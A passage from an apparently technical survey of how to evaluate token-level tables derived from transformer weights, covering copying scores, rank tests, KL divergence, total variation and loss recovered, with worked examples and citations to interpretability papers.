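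The sum can copy a token even if neither head does. Suppose that attending to "cat" changes the logits of "cat", "dog" and "car" by 3, 4 and 0 in one head, and by 3, 0 and 4 in the other. "Cat" comes second in both rows, but the combined changes are 6, 4 and 4, so it comes first in the sum. If the diagonal cell is the largest in both rows, it is also the largest in the sum. But a diagonal cell in the top 5 of both rows can drop out of the top 5 of the sum, because each head may raise different tokens by enough to overtake it.

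Mihonarium's script then trains a new matrix of rank 64 to copy as many tokens as possible. Its accuracy estimates the best that a single head could reach, which makes a low score for a real head easier to interpret. At each step the script draws 1,024 tokens uniformly from the vocabulary, so rare tokens count as much as common ones. Training on text gives rare tokens much less weight, so a real head that uses its 64 dimensions equally well may still score lower because it copies rare tokens less accurately.

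Elhage and colleagues considered tests of this kind and noted that allowing the top k tokens makes room for variants of a word with a different capital letter or a leading space. They chose to summarise copying by the eigenvalues of the OV table instead. An eigenvector here is a mixture of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the multiple is the eigenvalue. If it is positive, attending to the mixture raises the logits of the same mixture. The copying score is

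$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues. It is 1 if they are all positive and −1 if they are all negative. The numerator equals the sum of the diagonal cells, so the score uses the same cells as diagonal accuracy, but it adds up their sizes and ignores their ranks. Tokens with long vectors therefore have more influence.

The two measures can disagree completely, as these tables for a vocabulary of two tokens show:

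| Rows of the table | Rows where the diagonal is largest | Eigenvalue score |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (3, 1) | 1 of 2 | 1 |
| (−1, −2) and (−2, −1) | 2 of 2 | −0.5 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 of 2 | 1 |

The first table favours the same token whatever the head attends to, so it doesn't copy, but it gets a perfect score of 1. A table with 50,257 identical rows and a positive diagonal sum would also score 1, with a diagonal accuracy of 0.002%. The second and third tables differ by 2 in every cell and make identical predictions, but one appears to suppress copying and the other appears to copy. Centring each row before computing the eigenvalues fixes both problems. Tables with identical rows then have only zero eigenvalues, and the second and third tables both score 1.

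The eigenvalue score seems to work reasonably well in practice. Elhage and colleagues found that all the induction heads in a two-layer model had extremely high scores for both their OV and QK tables, and that the scores agreed with manual inspection. But they did not consider any of the available measures a fully robust definition of copying.

### Rank tests for other relations

A head may map a country to its capital or a verb to its past tense, and a diagonal test would miss this. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extend the rank test to such relations with a method called MAPS. They collect a set $D_R$ of token pairs for each relation $R$, such as "France" and "Paris", and compute a hit ratio from the head's OV table $O^h$:

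$$\phi_R(O^h) = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (s,t) \in D_R \text{ with } t \text{ in the top } k \text{ of row } s}{|D_R|}$$

The test for suppression reverses the sign of every score. The tests covered 20 relations in six models. For models with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, k was 1 for copying and 10 for most other relations. For the Llama-3.1 models, which have vocabularies of about 130,000 tokens, these values were raised to 3 and 25 because a larger vocabulary can express one concept with more tokens. The change also keeps the chance level nearly constant, since 10 out of 50,000 and 25 out of 130,000 are both about 0.02%.

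They classify a head as implementing a relation if at least 15% of the relation's pairs are hits, a threshold they chose after comparing trained heads with randomly initialised ones. This is far above chance, but a head described as mapping countries to capitals may still fail for 85% of the countries tested. The pairs include only single-token words, which leaves out many rare words.

Elhelo and Geva checked the scores against what the heads do on text. They gave the model short prompts such as "This is a document about England", converted each head's output at the last position into token scores, and computed the same hit ratio. They then correlated the two ratios across heads, first with each head attending only to the last position and then with normal attention. Some of the results for Llama-3.1 8B are:

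| Relation | Attention to the last position only | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Copying | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Work to location | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The table predicts well which heads copy names, but it predicts poorly which heads carry out some other relations. For the relation between a word and its last letter, the surrounding text clearly changes what the heads do. For the relation between a work and its location, the correlation is low even without surrounding text, so a mismatch between the raw embedding and the head's actual input seems a more likely cause.

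A head's table and its outputs can disagree about individual tokens even when this correlation is high. The correlation would be 1 if every head's outputs hit four times as many pairs as its table, or if the two had equal hit ratios but their hits came from different countries. Measuring the top-k overlap between a token's row in the table and the head's output for that token would detect this disagreement.

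Removing the heads with the highest scores gives separate evidence that they matter. In one model, this reduced accuracy on country-to-capital questions from 97% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95%. Accuracy on control tasks barely changed. This supports using MAPS to find important heads, but it doesn't test the individual scores in their tables, because removing a head removes everything it does.

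### The top 1,000 bigrams in OLMo-7B

Some researchers rank all the cells in a table together instead of ranking each row separately. In *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this to follow how OLMo-7B, an open language model, learned bigrams during training.

A jet expansion replaces the output of a nonlinear layer, such as an MLP, with a weighted average of truncated Taylor series. Each series is centred on one of the contributions that the layer receives, and the expansion keeps the difference from the true output as a remainder. In the simplest version, each series has only its constant term:

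$$\gamma(x_1 + x_2) = w_1\gamma(x_1) + w_2\gamma(x_2) + \text{remainder}, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

Repeating this for later layers splits the model into paths from input to output. A path with no attention layers depends only on the current token, so evaluating it for every token gives a bigram table. Chen and colleagues used the direct path, including the final normalisation, and paths through a single MLP for their case studies.

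The remainder can be large. If $\gamma(x) = x^2$ and both weights are one half, the expansion gives 2.5 for an input of 1 + 2, where the correct output is 9. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the expansions don't approximate the model in any strict sense, and that how closely they match its output has to be tested empirically. They report cosine similarities close to 1 between expansions and model logits on 100 sentences. Those expansions used the residual streams from the sentences themselves, so the result doesn't apply to the bigram tables.

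Chen and colleagues extracted bigram tables from checkpoints across 555,000 training steps and took the 1,000 highest-scoring bigrams at the last checkpoint as the correct answers. The hit ratio for each earlier checkpoint is the share of these bigrams that also appear in that checkpoint's top 1,000. The ratio rose steadily through training, even though the loss improved only slightly after the first 50,000 steps. They take this as a sign that the model kept acquiring useful bigrams that the loss hardly reflected.

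The hit ratio compares the model's table with its final table, not with text. It therefore reaches 100% at the last step by construction, even if the final bigrams are nonsense. The rise shows that the top of the table settled gradually. Better bigram predictions could cause this, but so could slow changes in the lengths of token vectors or in cells that have almost no effect on the loss.

The bigrams are some evidence of real learning. Early lists contained meaningless pairs such as "ICU" followed by "irling", but by about step 200,000 most of the top ten were meaningful. The score for "at least" rose very high and then fell, perhaps because the model learned how many other words can follow "at". The score for "make sure" was still rising at the end of training.

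Chen and colleagues also compared the bigram table with corpus data. They multiplied each probability in the table by the first token's frequency in a corpus, then added up the results for the top 1,000 bigrams in the empirical data. This total grew during training, which they interpret as growing alignment with the text. Unlike the hit ratio, the total depends on what people wrote, but a higher total is better only until it reaches those bigrams' real share of the text. If "of the" makes up 0.6% of a corpus and the table gives "the" twice its true probability after "of", the pair adds 1.2% to the total, which can hide underestimates for other bigrams.

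Neither measurement covers many tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a list of 1,000 bigrams can include at most 2% of the tokens as inputs and 2% as outputs. Every row outside the list could be wrong without affecting the hit ratio.

The tokens in a top-k list depend on how the researcher ranks the cells. Ranking by joint probability would put "of the" far above "Burkina Faso", and ranking by conditional probability would reverse them. Raw scores depend on vector lengths and on the uncertain scale of each row. Elhelo and Geva avoid ranking the whole table for similar reasons, and because the top entries may come from only a few rows. They first select the tokens whose embeddings a head lengthens most relative to their original size, and then take the highest scores in those tokens' rows. In GPT-2 XL, these pairs hardly overlapped with the highest-scoring pairs in the whole table, with only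 about 1% of the pairs in either set appearing in both on average.

### Near-ties and large errors

A top-1 match can fail because of a trivial difference and succeed despite an enormous one. Suppose the reference gives three tokens, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21:

| Table's probabilities for A, B, C | Top-1 match | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39, 0.40, 0.21 | No | 0.0003 |
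| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | Yes | 1.71 |

The first row is almost perfect but fails because two nearly tied tokens have swapped places, while the second passes despite being far too confident. A larger k makes near-ties at the top less important, but it creates new ones at the edge of the list and can fill the list with implausible tokens. If "Faso" has a probability of 0.96 after "Burkina", the other nine tokens in the top 10 share at most 4% of the probability.

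Measuring the margin between scores avoids some of these problems. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Forbidden Facts*, 2023) studied how Llama-2 chat models obey an instruction not to say a particular word. For each attention head, they fed in a token's embedding and compared the resulting log-odds of that token with those of another random token. They averaged the difference over random pairs to get the head's suppression score. This score averaged −1.22 for the ten heads that contributed most to avoiding the forbidden word, and 0.12 for the rest.

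These margins don't determine ranks. Suppose the other scores in a row of 50,000 follow a normal distribution around a mean that is 1.22 above the diagonal cell. About one other token would score lower than the diagonal cell if the standard deviation were 0.3, and about 5,600 would if it were 1. Reporting both the margin and the rank shows whether a head suppresses the attended token strongly and whether it suppresses that token in particular. Even then, the table doesn't include the head's attention. Wang and colleagues found that one head outside the group responsible for the behaviour both attended more to the forbidden word and suppressed more strongly than a head inside the group.

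A high rank can also correspond to a negligible effect on the output. Chen and colleagues identified roles for several first-layer heads in OLMo-7B from their highest-scoring trigrams, then ablated the heads. The relevant logit fell by 0.157 for a head they associated with mathematics and LaTeX, but by only 0.0001 for one associated with "into account" and "into consideration", which changes the odds by about one part in 10,000. The trigram rankings alone did not show this difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that other components may duplicate what these heads do, and note that they examined only some of the paths.

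Rank tests are particularly weak at detecting a systematic error in rare output tokens. Suppose a table is perfect except that the score of every token in the rarer half of the vocabulary is 5 too low. The top-1 match still succeeds in every row where a common token comes first, and it may succeed even where a rare token does. For example, if the rare token "Faso" has a probability of 0.96 after "Burkina", and the remaining 0.04 is split among common tokens with at most 0.005 each, the error cuts the probability of "Faso" to 0.14. "Faso" still ranks first, but the loss on it is 1.93 nats higher whenever it follows "Burkina".

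## KL divergence and total variation distance

Unlike correlation, KL divergence and total variation distance compare probabilities, so they can detect a table whose scores have the right pattern but the wrong scale. However, both give little weight to unlikely output tokens, and the value of KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first.

### Definitions

Let $p$ be a row of reference probabilities and $q$ the matching row of the table after a softmax. Then

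$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_b p_b \log\frac{p_b}{q_b}, \qquad \mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_b |p_b - q_b|$$

The cross-entropy loss from predicting with $q$ equals the entropy of $p$ plus $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ (Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues, 2026, *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?*). The entropy is the same for every table, so the KL divergence is the avoidable part of the loss.

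Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two rows assign to the same set of tokens. It ranges from 0, when the rows are identical, to 1, when no token has nonzero probability in both rows. A value of 0.1 means that moving 10% of the probability between tokens would turn one row into the other.

Jensen-Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences from $p$ and from $q$ to their midpoint, $(p+q)/2$. Swapping the two rows doesn't change it, and it never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. When the rows are close, it is about a quarter of their KL divergence.

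### The two directions of KL divergence

Suppose the reference gives token B a probability of 0.02 and the table gives it one in a million, with the remaining probability on token A in both cases. The KL divergence is 0.178 nats with the reference first and 0.020 with the table first. If the table and the reference swap probabilities, the divergence is 0.020 nats with the reference first and 0.178 with the table first. Putting the reference first therefore penalises a table mainly for nearly ruling out tokens that do occur, while putting the table first penalises it mainly for making implausible tokens likely.

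For a table meant to predict text, the reference should be the first argument of the KL divergence, because only this direction measures extra loss. The other direction can still be worth reporting, since it is more sensitive to high scores for pairs that never occur.

If the table gives zero probability to a token that has nonzero probability in the reference, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is infinite, however small the reference probability is. A softmax of finite scores never produces a zero, but rounding can. Half-precision arithmetic rounds probabilities below about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ to zero, which affects tokens whose scores are more than about 17 below the top one. Computing log-probabilities directly from the scores avoids this. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, is infinite if an unsmoothed reference gives zero probability to a token that has nonzero probability in the table.

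A minimum probability also keeps the result finite, but it can hide errors. Akman and colleagues used a floor of 0.001, which capped the loss at 6.91 nats. Their models chose between only a few tokens, but in a unigram distribution over 50,000 tokens that follows Zipf's law exactly, only 87 tokens have a probability of at least 0.001. The same floor would replace every smaller probability in the table with 0.001, so the measure would not show how far the table underestimates any of those tokens' probabilities.

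### Adding an OV table to a base distribution

An OV table holds changes to logits, so a softmax of one of its rows doesn't give a prediction that the model ever makes. In the three-token example from the first section, the OV row for "hot" is (0, −2, 2), and its softmax gives "dog" a probability of 0.87. What the head does to the prediction depends on the logits that it adds to:

| Current token | Probabilities without the head (the, hot, dog) | Probabilities with the head | KL from without to with (nats) |
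|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.11, 0.79, 0.11 | 0.11, 0.11, 0.79 | 1.36 |
| dog | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.50, 0.01, 0.50 | 0.46 |

To test a head's OV table with KL divergence, a researcher can run the model on text and subtract the head's direct contribution from the logits. Adding the measured contribution back gives the reference distribution, and adding the table's predicted contribution instead gives the distribution to compare with it. Both must use the same final normalisation scale, or the comparison will mix errors in the table with errors in the scale.

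The KL divergence depends on the choice of base. If the base gives a token almost no probability, a large error in the table's value for how the head changes that token's logit can have little effect on the divergence. A unigram base is simpler, but it gives rare output tokens low probability in every row, even where the context makes one of them likely.

### How KL divergence weights errors

Suppose the table's logits equal the true ones plus an error $\delta_b$ for each output token. The softmax then gives

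$$q_b = \frac{p_b\, e^{\delta_b}}{\sum_c p_c\, e^{\delta_c}}$$

Taking the logarithm of $p_b/q_b$ and averaging over tokens drawn from $p$ gives an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{\delta}] - \mathbb{E}_p[\delta]$$

For small errors, $\log \mathbb{E}_p[e^\delta]$ is approximately $\mathbb{E}_p[\delta] + \tfrac12\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta)$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_b p_b\,(\delta_b - \bar\delta)^2, \qquad \bar\delta = \sum_b p_b\,\delta_b$$

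An error that is the same for every token cancels, as it should. The remaining error is squared and weighted by each output token's true probability. A Pearson correlation between logits gives all 50,000 output tokens equal weight, so it can rank two tables differently than KL divergence does.

The table below checks the approximation for true logits of (2, 1, 0), which give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

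| Errors in the three logits | Half the variance | KL, reference first | KL, table first | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 | 0.0020 | 0.03 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 0, 0, −2 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The approximation is good for small errors, and the direction hardly matters for them, but for errors of 2 it gives only the rough size of the KL divergence. It also gives the same value for overestimates and underestimates, whereas the true KL divergence is almost three times as large when the least likely token's score is 2 too high as when it is 2 too low.

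If the errors are small, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats corresponds by this formula to a typical logit error of about $\sqrt{2 \times 0.02}$, or 0.2. This applies to the tokens that are likely to come next, and the error for unlikely tokens could be many times larger.

If only one token's score is wrong, the variance is $p_b(1-p_b)\delta_b^2$, consistent with the earlier result for a single wrong cell. Averaging over running text also multiplies each row by the frequency of its input token. In the earlier example text, "the" follows "of" 24% of the time and "Faso" follows "Burkina" 96% of the time. A small error in the score for "of the" would add about 119,000 times as much to the occurrence-weighted average as an equal error in the score for "Burkina Faso". In a vocabulary average, the ratio is only 4.75. The "Faso" error still adds less because "Faso" already has nearly all the probability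 in its row, so a small change to its score hardly affects the prediction.

Averaging KL divergence over the vocabulary gives rare input tokens as much weight as common ones. Rare output tokens still get little weight, because KL divergence weights the columns within each row by probability.

The formula also shows how a wrong scale affects the KL divergence. If all the scores are $s$ times too large, the error is $\delta_b = (s-1)z_b$, and the KL divergence is roughly $\tfrac12(s-1)^2\mathrm{Var}_p(z)$ when $s$ is close to 1. A researcher can fit one constant to rescale the whole table and report the KL divergence before and after. For the earlier row of (16, 8, 0), compared with a reference of (2, 1, 0), dividing the scores by 8 lowers the KL divergence from 2.57 nats to zero. The constant should be fitted on separate text, and the KL divergence before rescaling shows how well the weights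 alone predict the probabilities.

### Bounds between the two measures

Total variation responds less strongly to large errors than KL divergence does. For small errors, it is about half the average of $|\delta_b - \bar\delta|$, weighted by $p_b$, so doubling an error doubles total variation but quadruples KL divergence. Akman and colleagues use the fact that total variation is at most half the largest logit error. This bound is useful if every score is close to the true value. But in a table of 50,000 columns, a single irrelevant score that is off by 5 raises the bound to 2.5, which is uninformative because total variation can't exceed 1.

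A low KL divergence guarantees a low total variation. Pinsker's inequality, which Akman and colleagues also use, states that

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

For example, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats means that total variation is at most 0.1.

The guarantee in the other direction is much weaker. KL divergence is never larger than $\sum_b (p_b-q_b)^2/q_b$. Replacing every denominator with the smallest predicted probability, $q_{\min}$, and using the fact that a sum of squares is at most the square of the sum of absolute values, gives

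$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \le \frac{4}{q_{\min}}\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q)^2$$

With three tokens and a smallest probability of 0.1, a total variation of 0.01 limits the KL divergence to 0.004 nats. In a row of 50,000 tokens, the smallest probability might be $10^{-10}$, and the same total variation would give a limit of four million nats. Even if the table gave every token the same probability, the limit would be 20 nats, although the KL divergence from uniform can't exceed 10.8 nats. The rarest output tokens determine $q_{\min}$, so the bound is useless for checking a table's predictions about them.

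The two measures can also differ greatly in practice. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 0.01, the table gives it $10^{-12}$, and both put the remaining probability on the same other token. Total variation is then only 0.01, but the KL divergence is 0.22 nats. A researcher who reports only total variation could miss that the table gives almost no probability to a token that occurs once in a hundred times.

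### A straight-line fit to the logits

Experiments on the shape of a model's output show how little a good fit to the logits reveals about the probabilities. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, sorted the logits at each position from highest to lowest and found that they fall almost on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rank:

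$$z_{(r)} \approx \mu - \alpha \log r$$

For the 2,000 highest logits, this line accounted for about 99% of the variance in all ten models tested. This share, $R^2$, is the square of the Pearson correlation between the fitted and actual values.

They then tested how well the line could stand in for most of the vocabulary. They kept the top 100 logits exactly, fitted the line to those 100, used it to fill in all the lower ranks, and compared the resulting probabilities with the model's own. The averages over 9,880 positions per model were:

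| Model | $R^2$ on the top 100 | KL (nats) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.972 | 0.085 | 0.079 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.969 | 0.081 | 0.077 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.967 | 0.060 | 0.059 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.957 | 0.068 | 0.072 |

The model with the highest $R^2$ also has the highest KL divergence. This is possible because $R^2$ measures the fit to the top 100 tokens. The reconstruction has no error on those tokens ($\delta = 0$ in the variance formula), so all of the KL divergence comes from errors in the scores of the other tokens.

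Those errors could be large. If the tokens outside the top 100 held 10% of the probability and their scores were all wrong by the same amount, a KL divergence of 0.08 nats would mean the scores were about 1.15 too high or 1.65 too low. Errors of that size would multiply the tokens' odds relative to the top 100 by 3.2 or divide them by 5.2. Keeping the top 500 logits lowered the KL divergence for Pythia-1B to 0.029 nats.

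The test for a token table is stricter than the one for this reconstruction, because Narashiman and colleagues compared ranks without checking which token held each rank. Their results would have been the same if the lower ranks had been filled in with the right scores for the wrong tokens.

Their training results separate pattern from scale even more clearly. Before training, a linear fit to the top 500 logits of Pythia-1B had an $R^2$ of 0.991 and a slope $\alpha$ of 0.20. After training, $R^2$ was 0.986 and the slope was 1.62. The untrained logits fit a line slightly better than the trained ones, as do sorted random numbers from a normal distribution, which have an $R^2$ of about 0.99. If both lines extended across 50,000 tokens ranked in the same order, the two rows of logits would have a correlation of exactly 1, but the KL divergence from the trained to the untrained row would be about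 6.5 nats.

### One row for many contexts

When the reference is the full model, each row of a token table has to stand for many different predictions. Let $p_c$ be the model's distribution in context $c$, for all contexts that end in the same token, and let $\bar p$ be their average. For any row $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_c\,\|\,q)\big] = \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_c\,\|\,\bar p)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q)$$

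The first term on the right measures how much the model's prediction depends on the earlier context. It doesn't involve the table, so it sets the same minimum for every possible row.

In the three-token example, suppose that half of the occurrences of "the" come after an earlier "hot", and that the head puts all its attention on that "hot". In the other half, the head does nothing. The model then predicts "hot" with a probability of 0.79 in the first case and "dog" with a probability of 0.79 in the second. The direct path's row for "the" has an average KL divergence of 0.68 nats from these predictions. The lowest average any single row could achieve is 0.29 nats, so only the remaining 0.39 nats comes from a poor choice of row.

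Reporting the two terms separately keeps a researcher from blaming a table for leaving out information it cannot contain. The best row is the model's average prediction, $\bar p$, which need not match the bigram distribution in the training text. For a rare input token, the estimate of $\bar p$ comes from few contexts, so some of them should be held out for testing. Otherwise $\bar p$ will fit the sampled contexts too closely, and the estimated minimum will be too low.

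### N-gram rules chosen for each context

A longer context can lower this minimum. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tested how closely rules that use up to seven tokens of context could match a transformer's predictions. Each rule keeps, drops, or replaces each context token with a wildcard that matches any token. It then predicts the next token from how often each continuation followed the resulting pattern in the training text. There are two such rules with at most one token of context, the unigram and bigram distributions, and 378 with up to seven.

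Nguyen trained most of the models on TinyStories (480 million tokens) and repeated experiments on Wikipedia. For each context, the best rule was the one with the smallest total variation distance from the model's prediction. The rules use unsmoothed counts and give most tokens zero probability, so the KL divergence from the model to a rule would usually be infinite, while total variation is always finite.

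To make the results easier to interpret, Nguyen also measured top-1 agreement. When several tokens tie for first place, the score is the number of tokens ranked first in both distributions divided by the number ranked first in either. The model and the rules agreed for 79% of predictions on TinyStories and 68% on Wikipedia.

A fixed n-gram model may agree with the transformer less often than these figures, because the rule here is chosen separately for each prediction it has to match. Nguyen presents the result as a description of the model's predictions, not an explanation of them. A token table has one row per input token and doesn't choose between rules, so it should be compared with the agreement for a single fixed rule, such as the bigram.

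Nguyen also examined how the match depends on how often a context occurs, using about 6,000 seven-token contexts sampled across a wide range of counts. The transformer's predictions were generally closer to the rule that uses all seven tokens for contexts that occurred more often. But the distances varied widely for all except the most common contexts. Among contexts that occurred only once, some predictions were close to the rule and others had almost nothing in common with it.

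For a context that occurs once, the full rule gives all its probability to the single token that followed. The total variation distance is then one minus the model's probability for that token, so a good model can be far from the rule just because other continuations were plausible. Rows for rare input tokens in a bigram table have a milder form of this problem. In the earlier example of a token with 20 equally likely successors, the expected total variation distance between the true distribution and the raw counts is 0.36 after 20 occurrences, 0.12 after 200 and 0.04 after 2,000. Each tenfold increase in occurrences reduces this noise only about threefold, compared with tenfold for KL divergence.

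Disagreement between training runs better indicated where the rules would work. Nguyen trained five models that differed only in the order of the training data and measured the average total variation distance between their predictions. When the five models agreed on a context, there tended to be a rule whose predictions were close to all of theirs, even if the context was rare.

Part of this relationship is guaranteed because total variation obeys the triangle inequality. If two models' predictions are 0.3 apart, any rule must be at least 0.15 from them on average. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so total variation is more convenient for this kind of argument. The new finding is that when models agreed, a simple rule usually described their predictions.

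The distance between training runs is also a useful baseline for token tables. If a table is further from its own model than a second training run is, using the table changes the predictions more than retraining would. Averaging the comparison separately for common and rare input tokens would show whether large distances in the rare rows are specific to the table or whether predictions for those tokens also vary between runs. The triangle inequality sets no minimum distance between a table and the model whose weights it was computed from, because the table can reproduce the quirks of that particular run.

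### Text sampled from a bigram model

Loss measurements can also show how a KL divergence changes during training. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on sequences sampled from unigram and bigram models of the Pile. In text sampled from a bigram model, the correct distribution for the next token is the bigram row for the current token. A checkpoint's expected loss on this text is therefore the entropy of those rows, which stays the same throughout training, plus the KL divergence from the rows to the checkpoint's predictions.

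The loss fell as the models learned simple statistics, rose as they came to rely on more complex ones, and then fell again to a lower level than before. Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall to in-context learning, in which a model uses patterns in its input text.

The second fall makes this test harder to use as evidence about a token table. A late checkpoint may predict sampled bigram text well because it has picked up the statistics of the sample, rather than because its weights contain an accurate bigram table. Measuring the loss only near the start of each sequence would give the model less preceding text to learn from.

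Sampled text has an advantage over real text as a reference, because the researcher knows the correct probabilities exactly. A rare token's row may poorly estimate what follows the token in English, but it is the true distribution for the sample. Rare input tokens are as rare in the sample as in the corpus, but the researcher can give them more weight by starting many short sequences from tokens chosen uniformly from the vocabulary.

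Belrose and colleagues also connect n-gram frequencies to the averages and correlations that networks tend to learn first. They represent each token as a vector with a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the entry for $a$ at one position by the entry for $b$ at the next gives 1 if the pair occurs there and 0 otherwise, so the product's average is the pair's joint frequency. Bigram frequencies are therefore second-order statistics of the text, while unigram frequencies, which average single entries, are first-order.

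### Removing terms from an attention score

Attention weights add up to one at each position, so KL divergence can also test a QK table. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) used it in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* to find which parts of the first attention layer's scores matter in GPT-2 small. Because this layer reads the sum of a token embedding and a position vector, each score splits into six terms. One depends on both tokens, one on both positions, and two on one token and the other token's position. The remaining two come from the query bias, and one depends only on the attended token and the other only on its position.

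A term's contribution was measured by subtracting it from the attention scores, applying the softmax again, and calculating the KL divergence from the altered weights to the actual ones. By the variance formula, a small term's contribution depends on how much the term varies across the tokens that receive attention.

Putting the altered weights (those computed without the term) first ranks terms that concentrate attention above terms that spread it out. Suppose a head can attend to two tokens. A term that changes the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.99, 0.01) contributes 1.61 nats, but one that changes them from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.5, 0.5) contributes only 0.64. Both terms change the difference between the two pre-softmax scores by 4.6. Reversing the order would reverse the preference, so a ranking that holds in both directions is more convincing.

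The comparison between tokens, the comparison between positions and both bias terms contributed heavily, while the two mixed terms contributed less. In the head that Kamoda and colleagues label 7, the bias term for the attended token had a Spearman correlation of −0.68 with token frequency, so it tends to give rarer tokens higher attention scores. A QK table for this head that left out the query bias would systematically underestimate attention to rare tokens. In head 1, the correlation was only −0.31.

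Kamoda and colleagues then tested part of their weight analysis on real text. They used the two terms that depend only on position to predict how strongly a token at position 500 would attend to each earlier position, and compared this with attention weights averaged over passages from OpenWebText. Both heads' position terms favour nearby tokens, but the prediction resembled the observed pattern for head 7 and not for head 1.

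They attribute the mismatch to head 1's token comparison, which gives very high scores to identical tokens. Its token scores ranged from about −47 to 127, while its position scores spanned only about 40. GPT-2 small divides these scores by 8 before the softmax, so the token comparison could change the log-odds between two attended tokens by up to about 22, compared with about 5 for position. A description based on position alone can therefore capture the position scores accurately and still be wrong about where the head attends.

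## Loss recovered when the table replaces part of the model

A researcher can also replace a component's output in the running model with the output of the table that describes it, then measure how much worse the model predicts text. The result is a percentage called loss recovered, which depends heavily on the baseline and can reach 100% even when the table changes many of the model's predictions.

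### The procedure

*Beyond Redundancy* and other papers use this measure for sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a layer's vectors as a small number of active features. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes three runs over the same text, which work equally well for a table. The researcher runs the intact model, runs it again with the component ablated (its output removed or replaced with something uninformative), and runs it once more with the table's output in the component's place. Then

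$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{table}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

A score of 0% means the average loss with the table is the same as with the ablation, and 100% means it is the same as the intact model's. The score is negative if the loss is higher with the table than with the ablation, and above 100% if the table lowers the loss below the intact model's.

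For a single attention head, the gap in the denominator is often small, so a precise score can require many tokens. Suppose ablating a head raises the loss from 3.300 to 3.310 nats, and using the table in its place gives a loss of 3.302, for a score of 80%. If the difference between the table's loss and the intact loss has a standard deviation of 0.2 nats across tokens, a test on 10,000 tokens has a standard error of 0.002 nats, or 20 percentage points of the score. A million tokens would reduce it to 2 points.

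The researcher should average the losses over positions before dividing. At a position where the ablation raises the loss by 0.001 nats and the table raises it by 0.01, the loss recovered is −900%, and a few such positions could dominate an average of ratios. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found this problem with a similar ratio for circuits, which are subsets of a model's connections that carry out a task. Circuits with good overall scores scored extremely poorly on some samples, mainly where the denominator, the model's own effect, was small.

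### What the table replaces

The narrowest test of a head keeps the attention weights from a run of the intact model and uses the OV table only to compute what the head adds to the logits, $\sum_j A^h_{nj} O^h_{t_j}$. A broader test also computes the attention weights from the QK table.

In the three-token example from the first section, suppose the current token is "the" and the head divides its attention equally between "the" and an earlier "hot". The OV row for "the" is zero, so the logits are (0, 1, 1), and "hot" and "dog" each get a probability of 0.42. If the QK table wrongly put all the attention on the earlier "hot", the logits would be (0, 0, 2). When the next token is "hot", this mistake raises the loss by 1.38 nats, even though the OV table is correct.

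An OV table contains logits, but later layers take vectors of $d$ numbers as input. For the replacement to affect those layers, the researcher has to insert $e_{t_j} W^h_{OV}$, the vector that the unembedding would turn into the table's row. This can give a different score from adding the row directly to the final logits.

A direct-path table can also replace the entire model, with the softmax of the current token's row as the prediction. Loss recovered is then a rescaled version of the table's loss. It normally can't reach 100%, because no table with one row per current token can have a lower loss than the text's own bigram distribution.

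### The choice of baseline

This invented example shows how the baseline affects a complete predictor's score. The intact model has a loss of 3.3 nats, the table 5.5 and the bigram distribution 5.0.

| Baseline | Baseline loss | Table's score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram frequencies | 7.5 | 48% | 60% |
| Uniform guess over 50,000 tokens | 10.8 | 71% | 77% |
| Model's predictions paired with the wrong next tokens | 14.0 | 79% | 84% |

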